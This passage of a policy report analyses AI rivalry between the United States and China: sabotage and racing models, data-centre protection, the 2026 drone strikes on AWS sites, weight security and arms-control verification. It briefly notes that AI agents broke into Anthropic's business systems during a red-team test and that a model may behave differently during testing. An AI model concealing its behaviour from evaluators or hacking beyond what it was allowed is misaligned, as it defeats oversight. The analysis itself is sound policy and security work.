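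Root finds that the contest becomes less stable when it is repeated, or when pre-emptive strikes or "wonder weapons" from an AGI breakthrough are possible. These results are less surprising if one round can settle the contest. Suppose that successful sabotage could lead to a decisive weapon, making it worth 20 instead of 4. The country would gain 17 today, and d would have to be about 0.89 to make it hold back. Its rival might also be too weak to punish it later. In the last version of the model, Root adds the dangers that AGI poses to both countries, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could give them a reason to cooperate.

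*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents another RAND model, about racing rather than sabotage. In the model, two countries each choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner benefits more than the loser, and a rushed AGI carries greater risks.

To see how the result depends on those risks, suppose that winning is worth 100 more than losing. If the countries choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If one rushes while the other does not, it has an 80 per cent chance. If the winner rushed, both countries suffer a harm D.

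If the rival keeps to the normal pace, accelerating gains a country 0.3 × 100 = 30 and adds 0.8 × D of expected harm, so the country will accelerate if D is below 37.5. If the rival is already accelerating, joining in also gains 30 but adds only 0.2 × D of expected harm, because the rival would probably have built a rushed AGI anyway. The country will then accelerate if D is below 150.

| Harm from a rushed AGI | Best choice if the rival goes slowly | Best choice if the rival rushes | Kind of game |
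|---|---|---|---|
| Below 37.5 | Rush | Rush | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Between 37.5 and 150 | Go slowly | Rush | Trust dilemma |
| Above 150 | Go slowly | Go slowly | No dilemma |

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, the race is also likely to cause a war, a loss of control or damage to liberal democracy, so each country should want to go slowly as long as it can trust the other to do the same. Abraham and colleagues similarly find that cooperation becomes more stable when the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first, though both countries may still end up racing.

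Sabotage could help turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. If the threat of sabotage reduced a lone racer's chance of winning from 80 to 55 per cent, a country would gain from racing against a slow rival only if D was below about 9. Countries would then hold back to avoid much smaller risks. But they would still have to trust each other, and threats of sabotage could make that harder.

These models are better at explaining why countries get stuck than at predicting what they will do. Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody will build AGI, so their model can't represent a standoff that prevents it, the outcome Hendrycks and colleagues hope for. Both RAND models also treat each country as a single player, although competing companies make many of the decisions in the United States.

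### Is a standoff better than a race?

Whether a standoff is worth trying to bring about is a separate question from how likely it is. Delaney compares three possible futures: sabotage leads to a nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. People's rankings of these will depend on how bad they think a nuclear war would be, how likely they think researchers are to make superintelligence safe with and without extra time, and how much they would mind sharing power with China.

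Suppose a race carries a 20 per cent chance of a disastrous loss of control, and a slowdown would cut that to 10 per cent. If a nuclear war would be just as bad, MAIM is worth having only if it raises the chance of nuclear war by less than 10 percentage points. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would be half as bad, perhaps because more people would survive it, should accept an increase of up to 20 points.

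The answer affects what governments should build now. Supporters of MAIM would put data centres in remote places, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, and stop short of the strongest cybersecurity so that rivals could see what was happening inside and would have less need for missiles. Supporters of an American lead would harden data centres and threaten severe retaliation for any attack. Some RAND researchers reject both approaches. Mazarr prefers mutual restraint and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand the transition however it unfolds.

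Delaney recommends some steps whichever side is right. Better ways to check what rivals are doing would make a slowdown possible if governments wanted one. Progress in AI safety would shorten any slowdown they needed.

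## How can data centres and models be protected from attack and theft?

A government that expects rivals to sabotage its AI projects has a great deal to protect. Karl Mueller's chapter in the Perry World House collection lists laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies and the models themselves, as well as the people who build and pay for them. An attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins, and a defence against one may be useless against the others.

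### Protect, threaten or reassure

Mueller groups the ways of averting such attacks into three strategies. "Protect and preempt" relies mainly on deterrence by denial. A government can shoot down missiles, hide or harden its data centres, and build enough spare capacity to keep going after an attack. These defences don't depend on rivals believing a threat or promise, because they will be in place whatever the government decides later. But the government pays for them even if nobody attacks, and strict security can slow the research it protects. An incomplete defence may achieve little, since attackers can choose the weakest point. The "preempt" part means striking a rival's forces before it can use them. Such a strike between the United States and China could start a major war.

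"Threaten and respond" is deterrence by punishment. Missile strikes and hacking put few of the attacker's own people in danger, so the defender has to threaten the attacking country itself. Threatening to damage its AI projects may not be enough, because a country that is losing the race might be willing to sacrifice its own weaker project to destroy the leader's. A threat of heavier retaliation is harder to believe. Mueller mentions that a government could make it more believable by placing likely targets near civilians, so that an attack would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend placing them away from civilians.

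"Reassure and reward" means giving a rival reasons to be content without attacking. A government might share technology, open its research to outsiders or deliberately leave its facilities vulnerable. Rewards work best when they continue only as long as the rival behaves well. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals trust actions more than words, so a government that is racing hard to develop AI will struggle to appear harmless.

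Covert attacks weaken all three strategies. A hacker who expects to stay hidden has little reason to fear retaliation. Protection is a weaker deterrent because covert attacks often take few resources. Mueller points out that deterrence by denial works only if attacking has some downside for the attacker, since otherwise even a tiny chance of success makes it worth trying. Reassurance is also less effective, because a rival that can sabotage a project secretly may accept the rewards and attack anyway.

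Nobody could bomb American data centres anonymously, and attacks small enough to hide usually do less damage. Mueller therefore considers better attribution of attacks worth having whatever else a government does, and he finds few other measures so free of drawbacks. Openness, for example, may calm a rival but may also help it find targets.

### Two strategies built on protection

In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding, which is safe only for a country whose forces will survive. Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter new weapons that a rival's AI might produce. Their priority is to avoid a disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, and to leave American leaders with as many choices as possible afterwards. They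 don't propose to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

A country confident that it could survive coming second in AI development would have less reason to start a preventive war. But that confidence is hard to have, because some of the weapons the country would need to counter don't exist yet. Even a good plan might be too slow if the rival's AI kept inventing new weapons.

Mazarr's strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. Under "restraint and reassurance", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. "Intelligence and awareness" means learning as much as possible about AI progress abroad and being able to trace attacks. Third, the United States would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. The fourth and most important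 element is resilience, both in the AI industry and across society.

Mazarr objects that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when guaranteed retaliation kept the peace. He wants to recreate that guarantee by hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, and by keeping enough ways to strike back that no attacker could expect to escape retaliation.

A data centre that survives an attack can keep working but cannot strike back, unlike a missile submarine, which can survive a first strike and destroy the attacker's cities. Retaliation would have to come mostly from armed forces that the United States and China already have. Protection adds deterrence by denial, because an attack that leaves the rival's AI project running achieves little.

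Some of Mazarr's elements also work against each other. He wants the United States to conceal parts of its AI industry while finding out as much as it can about China's. If China did the same, the United States would learn less about China's industry, and each government would have more reason to fear what the other was hiding.

### How much does spreading out help?

If a developer has all its computing at one site, an attack might destroy it with probability 0.8. If the developer splits that computing between two sites, and each is destroyed independently with probability 0.8, the chance of losing both is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. With 20 such sites, the chance of losing all of them is 0.8²⁰, or about 0.01.

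Even with this protection, only four of the 20 sites would survive on average. Whether that is enough depends on what the developer needs to save. One surviving copy of the weights is enough to preserve a model, but the developer may need most of its chips to finish training a new one on schedule.

| Equal sites | Chance of losing everything | Chance of losing everything if there is also a 5% risk of a shared failure | Chance of keeping at least half the computing, without a shared failure |
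|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 81% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 66% | 36% |
| 20 | 1% | 6% | 0.3% |

Dividing the computing between 20 poorly defended sites almost guarantees that the developer will lose more than half of it. Dispersal works much better alongside other defences. If those defences cut the chance of each site being destroyed to 30 per cent, the developer would keep at least half its computing about 98 per cent of the time with 20 sites, against 70 per cent with one. Dispersal also forces the attacker to find more targets and use more missiles, a benefit not included in the table.

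The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. All 20 sites may draw power from the same grid, buy cooling equipment from the same supplier or run the same management software. A hacker who finds a flaw in that software may be able to shut down every site at once. With 20 sites, the table's 5 per cent risk of a shared failure makes a total loss about five times as likely, and building more sites can't reduce the chance of a total loss below 5 per cent. Delaney describes an extreme case in which a few nuclear weapons explode high above the United States and damage electronics and power lines across the country, so distance between data centres would be little help.

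### Data centres in the war with Iran

On 1 March 2026, after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing to businesses and governments. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called this the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

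The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages affected banking and payments. The disruption was mostly local, and AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) contrasts it with earlier AWS software failures, which caused problems worldwide.

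AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres, so that if one zone fails the others can take over. The Bahrain region lost one zone in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026) describes a reported strike on the company's site there at the start of April, a day after Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened American companies.

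In September AWS stopped trying to recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved. AWS had been urging them to leave since March, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, and they had a month between the two failures in Bahrain to do so.

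AWS admitted that the damage in Bahrain was more than its system of zones could withstand. The zones in a region are no more than 100 kilometres apart so that data can travel quickly between them. They are far enough apart that a fire or a burst pipe won't affect two at once, but an enemy with drones can reach both. Customers with a copy in another part of the world were much safer.

These attacks are evidence of how exposed data centres are. AWS had guards, fences and cameras, which keep out intruders but don't stop drones. The attacks are not an example of MAIM, since the Revolutionary Guards said they chose the data centres because they supported American military and intelligence networks, according to Free Press Journal, and not because anyone was close to building superintelligence. The attacks also show a limit of deterrence by punishment, since Iran was already being bombed and had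 less to lose by hitting another target.

The UAE responded by rethinking one of the largest AI projects outside the United States. It had planned to put data centres using 5 gigawatts of power on one 26-square-kilometre campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the government will probably spread most of them across the country and may build some underground, with the most sensitive ones inside mountains. It also plans to use air defences and blast-resistant concrete. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going ahead as planned.

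A building that needs as much electricity as a large city is difficult to keep secret, and hiding this site had already failed. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening the first part of the campus, Stargate UAE. The video included a map showing its location, which had not been public.

Dispersal also slows training. Thousands of chips constantly exchange results while a large model is being trained, and Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* explains that these exchanges take longer when the chips are far apart. The same budget then pays for less training. A finished model is easier to run across separate sites, because they can answer different users without exchanging data.

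### Five levels of security against theft

More sites also give thieves more places to steal from. If they had a 2 per cent chance each year of copying a model's weights from any one site, a developer with 20 sites would face about a one-in-three chance each year of at least one theft.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, defines five security levels based on the attackers a developer could probably keep out.

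| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources of those attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
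| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

People still use these levels, but the budgets date from before AI agents could do much of a hacker's work. It typically cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to take over a simulated company network, so $10,000 would pay for about 60 attempts. A developer that could keep out a lone professional in 2024 may no longer be able to, even if its defences haven't weakened.

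Outsiders can't easily tell what level of security the leading laboratories have reached, partly because publishing the details would help attackers. There also doesn't seem to be an agreed standard. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that government agencies and research centres agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. In June 2026 the White House told national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

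RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that, with enough effort, companies could already use proven technology to build data centres that run finished models and resist even advanced state attackers. Engineers would divide the system into sealed-off parts so that an intruder in one couldn't move freely to the next. They would connect some parts with data diodes, which let information through in only one direction, and use mathematical proofs to check important software.

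A data centre that serves users has to send answers out, but it can limit how much data leaves. Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the data centre can send out only 5 gigabytes a day. That is enough for about 800,000 answers of 1,000 words each, but a thief who took over the entire connection would need 400 days to copy the weights. A service with hundreds of millions of users has to send out far more data, so such a limit protects it much less. RAND recommends its design for national security and emergency response, where there are fewer users.

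### An intrusion and an arrest

Two incidents made public in October 2026 suggest that model weights may not be the easiest thing to steal from a laboratory. In the first, the security start-up Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems. Anthropic pays outside researchers to look for weaknesses. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's staff tried for a few days and failed, then handed the job to AI agents. In less than 12 hours, the agents found a way in through business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies.

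Cathedral reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said the intruders had not reached its source code or model weights. Its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Inc. Russia reported that Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, called the findings serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

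The barrier between Anthropic's office software and its weights apparently held, although we can't tell from a friendly intrusion how far a hostile one would have got. Some of the messages were about Anthropic's most advanced models. A rival that learned how the company trains them might be able to build similar ones without stealing any weights.

The other case involved an employee. On 30 September OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room where people discussed research and business plans. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. According to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, a camera the company had put in the room filmed the engineer checking behind the television. OpenAI said it saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

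National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. It adds that prosecutors had yet to prove the allegations in court and that the authorities had not publicly established a role for any foreign government. Such penalties should deter most employees, who have well-paid careers to lose, but they do much less to deter a government from recruiting one. A laboratory therefore has to limit what each employee can access, which is unpopular with researchers who work faster when they can talk freely.

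### Chips, plutonium and published weights

Someone who steals a model still needs chips to run it, and would need many more to train a better one. Advanced chips, like plutonium and enriched uranium, are hard to make, and inspectors can measure the quantity of each. This should help with the chip tracking that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

Governments can also use chips to bargain. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other American technology. Nuclear suppliers have struck similar deals, providing reactors and fuel to countries that accept limits on weapons work.

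The comparison is weaker in other respects. A state with half the plutonium it needs for a bomb has no bomb, but a developer with half as many chips can train the same model in roughly twice the time. Developers can also rent chips in another country over the internet, while a bomb-maker must physically have the plutonium. Chips go out of date within a few years, so smuggled ones lose value, but governments have to keep controlling each new generation. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the Perry World House collection, judged in 2025 that export controls were not enough to stop China from reaching rough parity with the United States.

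Chip controls and better security can do little to restrict access to models whose developers publish the weights. Within about three weeks in April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.6-27B and its competitor DeepSeek released V4, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). Alibaba's model has 27 billion weights, which at one byte each take up 27 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick.

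Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, so nonproliferation can keep a dangerous capability from terrorists only until somebody publishes a model that has it. Even perfect security at every closed laboratory would delay their access only by the months that open models lag behind closed ones. To delay it longer, governments would have to stop developers in several countries, including China, from publishing their most capable models.

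Rivals can also shorten the delay by distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. They need only ordinary access to the stronger model. IFP wants American agencies to help companies prevent distillation, but a company can't hide its model's answers from paying customers.

An American executive order signed on 2 June 2026 set up voluntary cooperation with AI developers and ruled out mandatory licences, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This was possible because Anthropic had kept the weights private and could stop serving the models. No government could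 have withdrawn Gemma 4 this way, because its weights are public.

### Should data centres stay vulnerable?

Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller want AI facilities protected so well that attacking them would be pointless. Supporters of MAIM think this would remove the main restraint on a bid for dominance, so they would rather leave each side's projects exposed to attack, as the ABM Treaty left cities exposed. Delaney would keep the projects below level five on RAND's scale of security levels.

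The disagreement turns on what a frightened rival would do. Suppose the rival would lose L if the leading country became dominant, and thinks this will happen with probability p if nobody intervenes. A strike would prevent it with probability s, but would cost the rival W in war and retaliation. The rival gains by striking when

s × p × L > W

The table uses invented values, with W fixed at 30.

| Situation | s | p | L | Expected benefit of striking | Rival's choice |
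|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed data centres | 0.8 | 0.5 | 100 | 40 | Strike |
| Hardened data centres | 0.2 | 0.5 | 100 | 10 | Hold back |
| Exposed data centres, but the leader shows restraint | 0.8 | 0.2 | 100 | 16 | Hold back |
| Hardened data centres, and the rival fears for its survival | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 100 | Strike |

Hardening data centres prevents a war as long as the rival doesn't have too much to lose, a condition that fits Mazarr's expectation of gradual, uneven progress. A rival that believes its survival is at stake may attack even though it will probably fail. MAIM's supporters instead count on the leading state to show restraint while its data centres are exposed.

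Hardening also has a timing problem, which the table leaves out. Moving data centres underground takes years, and everyone can see the digging. A rival that would otherwise have waited may decide to strike while it still has a good chance of success. The leader could make this less likely by holding back its most alarming research until the move is finished, or by accepting that the rival will protect its own data centres too.

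Mutual vulnerability can keep the peace only if each country can spot a bid for dominance in time and stop it without starting a larger war. Both must be about equally exposed, or the safer one can race ahead. Mueller doubts that governments could easily arrange this. Nuclear rivals stayed vulnerable mostly because a few warheads do enormous damage and missile defence is difficult. The American AI industry is large and privately owned, with a lot of spare capacity, so making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be physically and politically hard.

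It is also hard to stay vulnerable to one rival without being vulnerable to everybody. In principle, a developer could aim for level three or four, which should stop criminals but not a determined superpower. But AI is giving less skilled attackers abilities that only states used to have, so an opening left for Chinese intelligence might let in a criminal gang a year later. Spies who get in to observe a project can also copy its weights, which would undermine the nonproliferation that Hendrycks and colleagues want alongside MAIM.

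Even people who think the great powers should stay exposed to each other have reason to want protection against thieves, criminals and smaller states. But some of those protections also work against great powers. The UAE is considering underground data centres because of Iranian drones, and burying them would also make them harder for China or the United States to destroy.

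## Can rivals see enough of each other's AI for threats or agreements to work?

Governments need some idea of what their rivals are doing, whether they threaten each other's AI projects or agree to limit them. A government that cannot tell when a rival has violated a limit doesn't know when to act. If it often wrongly concludes that a violation has occurred, the rival has little reason to comply, since it may be punished anyway.

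A threat is weaker when the government making it misses real violations or sees violations that didn't happen. Let d be the chance that it notices a real violation, and f the chance that it wrongly sees one when the rival is complying. If it carries out its threats with probability c and doing so inflicts harm P, breaking the rule raises the rival's expected harm by (d − f) × c × P. If c is 0.5 and P is 200, that increase is 80 with good intelligence (d = 0.9, f = 0.1) but only 20 with poor intelligence (d = 0.6, f = 0.4), even though the government is just as strong and just as willing to act.

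Agreements have the same weakness. A country that slows its research wants to know that its rival has slowed too. This requires verification, which means checking, by inspection or technical means, that a party is keeping an agreement.

### What outsiders can see

Miles Brundage, in the Perry World House collection, is fairly hopeful that governments can observe each other's compute. Large data centres are hard to miss, and only a few companies make the best chips, so governments can already estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has. It is harder to know who is using it. Brundage cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese companies got around American chip controls by flying suitcases of hard drives to other countries. He also doubts that outside signals alone could ever show whether chips are being used for civilian or military work.

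Missiles gave arms inspectors better clues than AI models do. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles with identical first stages, the SS-20 and the SS-25. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, and inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. A model's weights give off no comparable signal. Even with full access to the weights, researchers have no generally accepted way to work out whether a model would escalate a conflict, and the model may behave differently during testing.

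| | What outsiders can learn | What stays uncertain | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Location, size and power use | Who is using them, and for what | Records of use, visits by inspectors |
| Chips | Rough numbers made and shipped | Smuggled, stockpiled or rented chips | A register of chips |
| Training runs | Signs that a very large run is under way | Its purpose, and what the model will be able to do | Advance notice |
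| Algorithms | Whatever developers publish | Unpublished improvements | Little, without giving away trade secrets |
| Military use | What armies display or use in war | Most of the software in weapons and headquarters | Markings or separate hardware |

Brundage suggests treating compute a little like money in an audit. A chip can do only so many calculations a second, so inspectors could add up what a country's chips were doing and look for "dark compute" that nobody has explained. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and its records account for 95 per cent of their time over 30 days. The missing 5 per cent is equivalent to 5,000 chips running for the whole period. Whether that is alarming depends on what 5,000 chips can do, which changes as algorithms improve.

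### Sabotage on uncertain evidence

Threats of sabotage require the most from this evidence. In August 2025 Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that the United States and China would probably not observe each other well enough for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) to be stable. American spies could miss a breakthrough, letting China win the race before anyone responded, or misread a harmless project and start a war. In Arnold's example, officials in Washington order sabotage after noticing that China is stockpiling chips, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

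He thinks MAIM's supporters rely too heavily on chips, compute and data centres as signs of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations when it released its R1 model in January 2025, having spent much less than American developers. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow, and it is spread across many laboratories, including at least a dozen in the United States. Spying could itself cause a crisis, especially if spies steal research as well as watch it. Each government would also have reason to spread false information to make its own AI look less advanced.

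DeepSeek is good evidence that analysts can misjudge a developer, but weaker evidence that a country could gain a decisive lead unnoticed, because its R1 model caught up with the leading models rather than surpassing them.

False alarms may be the bigger problem. Suppose that one suspicious project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and that analysts recognise 90 per cent of the real bids but raise the alarm over 20 per cent of the harmless projects. Out of 1,000 suspicious projects, they would raise 45 correct alarms and 190 false ones. A government that ordered sabotage after every alarm would target a harmless project about four times in five. Even if analysts raised the alarm over only 5 per cent of the harmless projects, about half of their alarms would be false.

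Hendrycks and Khoja give Arnold the same answer they give their other critics, that any race to superintelligence would have this problem. They want governments to reduce the danger by checking where chips are and by using AI to help inspect data centres. They are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but it weakens some strategies more than others. A country that strengthens its power grid is safer even if it has misjudged its rival's progress, whereas a country planning sabotage has to judge that progress correctly to choose a target and a moment.

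### The arms control dead zone

Inspectors could reduce the guesswork, but governments may have good reasons to keep them out. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the Perry World House collection, look at how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

Nuclear technology has a fairly narrow range of uses. An inspector who visits a nuclear power station learns very little about the country's tanks or aircraft, so governments can let inspectors in without revealing much else. To find out what an AI model is for, an inspector might have to examine its algorithms, its training data and how an army or company uses it, which could expose military weaknesses and valuable trade secrets. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI is therefore in a "dead zone" for arms control, where inspections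 that reveal enough to verify an agreement also reveal too much for governments to accept. For this reason, they reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

AI could put other weapons in the dead zone too. Warships have cabins and life-support systems that help identify them, but a ship steered by AI doesn't need them, so a navy could fit missiles to an ordinary cargo ship. An army could also retrain software from a civilian drone network in hours, while such conversions used to take months.

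The think tank NIPP (2026) objects to AI arms control for a related reason. It argues that counting and capping work for weapons, whereas countries compete in AI over chips, factories, talent and energy. But inspectors can count chips and measure electricity. The dead zone is a strong argument against agreements about what AI is for, since inspectors would have to look inside the software, but a weaker one against agreements about how much compute a country uses.

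### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military uses of AI recognisable rather than trying to control AI itself. Their "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies, would set common standards for AI in weapons. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on special chips or separate networks, and record their reasoning in a form that people can check. Members would supply military AI only to countries that accepted the standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, works in a similar way.

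Rockets offer a precedent for military and civilian uses of a technology becoming easier to tell apart. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into hardened silos in remote places, while space agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground to lift heavier loads. Outsiders could then easily tell a missile from a space rocket, although nobody had made these choices for that purpose.

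Companies might join for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells at a higher price, and American chemical companies stood to lose up to $600 million a year if left outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Armed forces are large customers, so AI companies would want to meet their standards and help write them.

Separating missiles from space launchers suited the armed forces because silos protected the missiles, but with AI, armed forces gain by staying close to civilian technology. Help Net Security lists partnerships between weapons makers and AI developers, including Anduril with OpenAI and Lockheed Martin with Meta. An army that insisted on separate chips and models would probably pay more for systems that soon fell behind.

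A watermark can show that a system is military, but a country could leave the mark off a military system and claim it is civilian. To catch this, inspectors would have to search civilian computers, which brings back the problem of the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe accept that the cartel could work only if reaching AGI first would not let a country eliminate its rivals, cheating would not bring a large or lasting advantage, and the rules would not expose damaging company secrets. The first condition excludes the danger MAIM is supposed to address. A company could also train a superintelligence in a civilian data centre without breaking any rule about weapons. The cartel looks more useful for narrower problems, such as helping a navy tell an armed, crewless ship from a freighter.

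### A duty to declare large training runs

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement that would require the United States and China to declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computing on certain chips. Each could go ahead with a declared run as long as it let the other monitor it. The agreement would be less restrictive than a cap on AI because neither country would have to stop, and it would give each some protection from surprise.

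National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters to keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A technical body run by both countries would receive limited reports and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the reports conflicted with the evidence, the body could ask for access. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what would follow.

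To confirm that a training run had stayed below the threshold, monitors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. They might also need to see network traffic and some details of the training. From this they could work out how fast the country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. A long series of short reports might also show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how often its equipment fails, and a rival could store the reports until it had better AI to analyse them.

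Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), on which Daley draws, that the transparency needed to catch cheating on an arms agreement can also expose weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Sometimes no level of access would reveal cheating without exposing too much.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The agreement is worth 50 to a country if its rival keeps it. The country cautiously assumes that the rival will try to cheat. If the country failed to notice the cheating, it would lose 200.

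| Access for monitors | Chance of missing a violation | Expected loss from cheating | Cost of leaked secrets | Net value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 100 | 5 | −55 |
| Moderate | 10% | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Extensive | 2% | 4 | 60 | −14 |

Only moderate access makes the agreement worth signing. If AI halved the chance of missing a violation at every level of access but doubled the cost of leaks, because rivals could infer more from the same data, the net values would become −10, 0 and −72. The country would then no longer gain from any version of the agreement, even though monitoring had improved. If the cost of leaks rose by only a quarter, the value of moderate access would instead go up to 15.

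Daley fears a vicious circle. A country worried about spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying with the agreement. The agreement's opponents in the other country point to that doubt and demand more access, which makes the first country even more worried.

His main remedy is "filterability", which means designing the monitoring to show whether a country is complying and reveal as little else as possible. The inspected country should also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. If filtering brought the harm from leaks in the example back to its original level, moderate access with the better detection would be worth 20. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that filtering would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

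Even a well-designed compute threshold would become outdated. If better algorithms halved the compute needed each year, then after three years a developer could train an equally capable model with one-eighth as much, staying far below the threshold without cheating. A developer can also make an existing model more capable by letting it reason for longer, with no new training run to declare. Developers could also get around the rule by splitting a run between companies or countries. Monitors have to find secret runs quickly, because once a developer has trained and copied the model, it is too late for a warning.

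All this assumes both countries want to exchange warnings. Daley acknowledges that if a small lead could bring lasting dominance, the leading country would have little reason to take part.

### Three inspections or seven

Even with good technical evidence, governments still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspecting suspicious sites. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven.

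Suppose 50 suspicious tremors occurred in a year, five of them were secret tests, and inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have a 55 per cent chance. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious sites. But no calculation could show whether a 28 per cent risk of getting caught would deter Moscow, or whether four more inspections were worth the extra opportunities for spying.

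Opponents of a ban could also point out that a country might muffle a test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that opponents emphasised the conditions in which this would work best, while supporters emphasised how hard it would be and the consequences of getting caught. The countries had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

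A compute threshold would invite similar arguments about the smallest secret run that monitors must be able to detect, and how quickly they must detect it. Daley recommends that experts from both countries test the methods together before their governments take firm positions. Scientists did this for nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and he thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, also advises starting the technical work now, even if an agreement seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts.

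### Chips that report on their own use

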